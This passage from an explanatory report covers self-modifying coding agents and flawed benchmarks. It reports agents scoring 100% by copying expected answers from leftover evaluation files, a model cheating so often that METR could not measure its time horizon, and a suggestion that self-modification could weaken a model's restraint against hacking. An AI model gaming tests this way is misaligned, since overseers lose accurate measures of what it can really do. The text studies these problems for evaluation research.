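Training on instructions and human feedback appeared to strengthen the signal, while safety training partly kept it from leading to hacking. A model with a low hacking rate can therefore still be good at predicting the test. If so, a self-modification that weakened the model's restraint could raise the hacking rate quickly, because the model would not need to learn anything new.

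### Tests that leak, reject correct work or get cheated

The measured gap also depends on faults in the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on self-improving loops in which the agents could read files, including results left over from earlier evaluations. The agents copied the expected answer for the current case from these results. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% when given the same instructions but no tools or old files. Across six sets of tasks, agents with access to the old results always scored 100%, while scores without it ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

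The difference of 31.9 points may overstate the effect of the leak, because the agents also had no tools in the clean runs. With tools, they might have earned some of the lost points without the leak.

Tests can also reject working solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its evaluation page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

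The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. But faulty problems are concentrated among an agent's failures, and many self-modifying agents look there for things to fix. If an agent solved half of the 500 problems and failed all 82 faulty ones, about a third of its 250 failures would be on problems that a better agent might also fail.

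Cheating makes some results almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World gives the time-horizon estimates from three ways of counting the attempts in which the model cheated.

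| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure assumes that the model could not have solved any of the five honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. The 60% figure rests on only five tasks. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, leaving out the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

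METR's usual rule is the safest of the three for a gate because it gives no credit for cheating that the testers detect, but it still counts undetected cheating as success. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post before publication.

### Whether failures steer the changes

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test the natural assumption that an agent understood and fixed a failure if its score rose after it studied the failure and changed itself.

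That system usually picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random, and a model reads the record of that failure and proposes an improvement. If the record guides the change, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks, and otherwise about as often.

In 145 modifications, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The success rate was 8.3% on chosen tasks and 11.6% on other tasks the parent had failed. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected an effect that large about 89% of the time, but smaller effects remain possible.

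The changes may still have been useful. The proposals are meant to be general improvements, which help with all failures alike. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

However, the average change had little net effect. On SWE-bench, a typical change in the main run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He simulated runs in which individual changes could help or hurt but had no effect on average. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rules, the best simulated score was typically 51%, close to the real 50%. Selection among undirected changes is therefore enough to explain the rise. Because the simulation took its settings from the real runs, it cannot rule out other explanations.

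The analysis also offers a new explanation for why the system did better when agents edited themselves than when the original agent wrote all the changes. Self-editing produced more working agents to select from. On SWE-bench, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% of the original agent's edits, and on Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. There was no sign that better agents made better edits.

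In a separate experiment, feedback did influence the changes but still caused harm. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 questions while following short written instructions. It then received one of its failures, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. In half of the experiment, the instructions contained three deliberately wrong rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten.

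| Starting instructions | Repair of the failure shown | Repair of other failures | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| With wrong rules added | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

Rewrites of the sensible instructions corrected the answer to the question shown about half of the time, but they broke 31% of the answers that had been right. Many of the broken answers were in the wrong form because the rewrite had dropped a line about answer length and format. In a second experiment, where the model could not edit that line, average losses on new questions were at most one point. A gate that checked only whether a change fixed the failure that prompted it would have accepted about half of the harmful rewrites.

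The model's explanations of its failures were sometimes wrong as well. One planted rule told it to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the test expected "5". In 12 rewrites that followed such failures, the model never removed the rule. In six, it blamed the failure on not following the rule, although it had followed it, and two rewrites stated the rule more firmly. An agent rewarded for plausible diagnoses could have been rewarded here for making the fault worse.

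### Choosing changes without task scores

If the scores used for selection cause over-optimisation, one remedy is to stop using them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE that never runs its candidates on tasks while it evolves. In each round it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
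2. The system implements each one separately in a copy of the agent.
3. The model compares the seven programs, picks out the parts that work together and builds them into one new agent.
4. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes fixed checks that it runs and can use its tools.

The experiment compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, both of which selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All three systems started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as their model. The figures are averages over three runs.

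| Benchmark | Initial agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, the 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided it and lost about one point on each of the other two benchmarks. Goodhart failure doesn't explain this whole gap, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other two, without using scores from any of the three. Those 60 tasks must therefore have had more room for improvement, whatever the method. That leaves the difference between the methods on the other two benchmarks, about 5 to 10 points, which selection might explain.

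A variant of ELITE tests this more directly. It kept the seven separate candidates but selected the one that scored best on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. It reached 91.7% on that benchmark, about six points above the standard version, but scored 3.3 and 7.3 points below it on the other two. Selecting by score helped on the benchmark that supplied the scores and may have hurt on the others, though this variant ran only once.

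With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the contrast was weaker. ELITE finished 4.4 points behind the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro and was again ahead on the other two benchmarks, but this time the Huxley-Gödel Machine also gained 6 and 8 points on those two. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines each ran only once with this model. Several members of the ELITE team, including Schmidhuber, also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

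OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If 30% of the 60 chosen tasks rejected correct solutions, an honest agent could score at most 70%, but all three systems scored well above that. The chosen tasks may be sounder than average, or some of the broken tasks may accept wrong solutions.

Evolving an agent with ELITE took about 5 hours and cost about $8 per run, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 810 task evaluations. Without its fixed checks, ELITE's average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the initial agent's 62.7%. Even with the checks, two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in one run lowered its score on SWE-bench Pro. The system could not detect these drops because the checks establish only that a new version works as a program.
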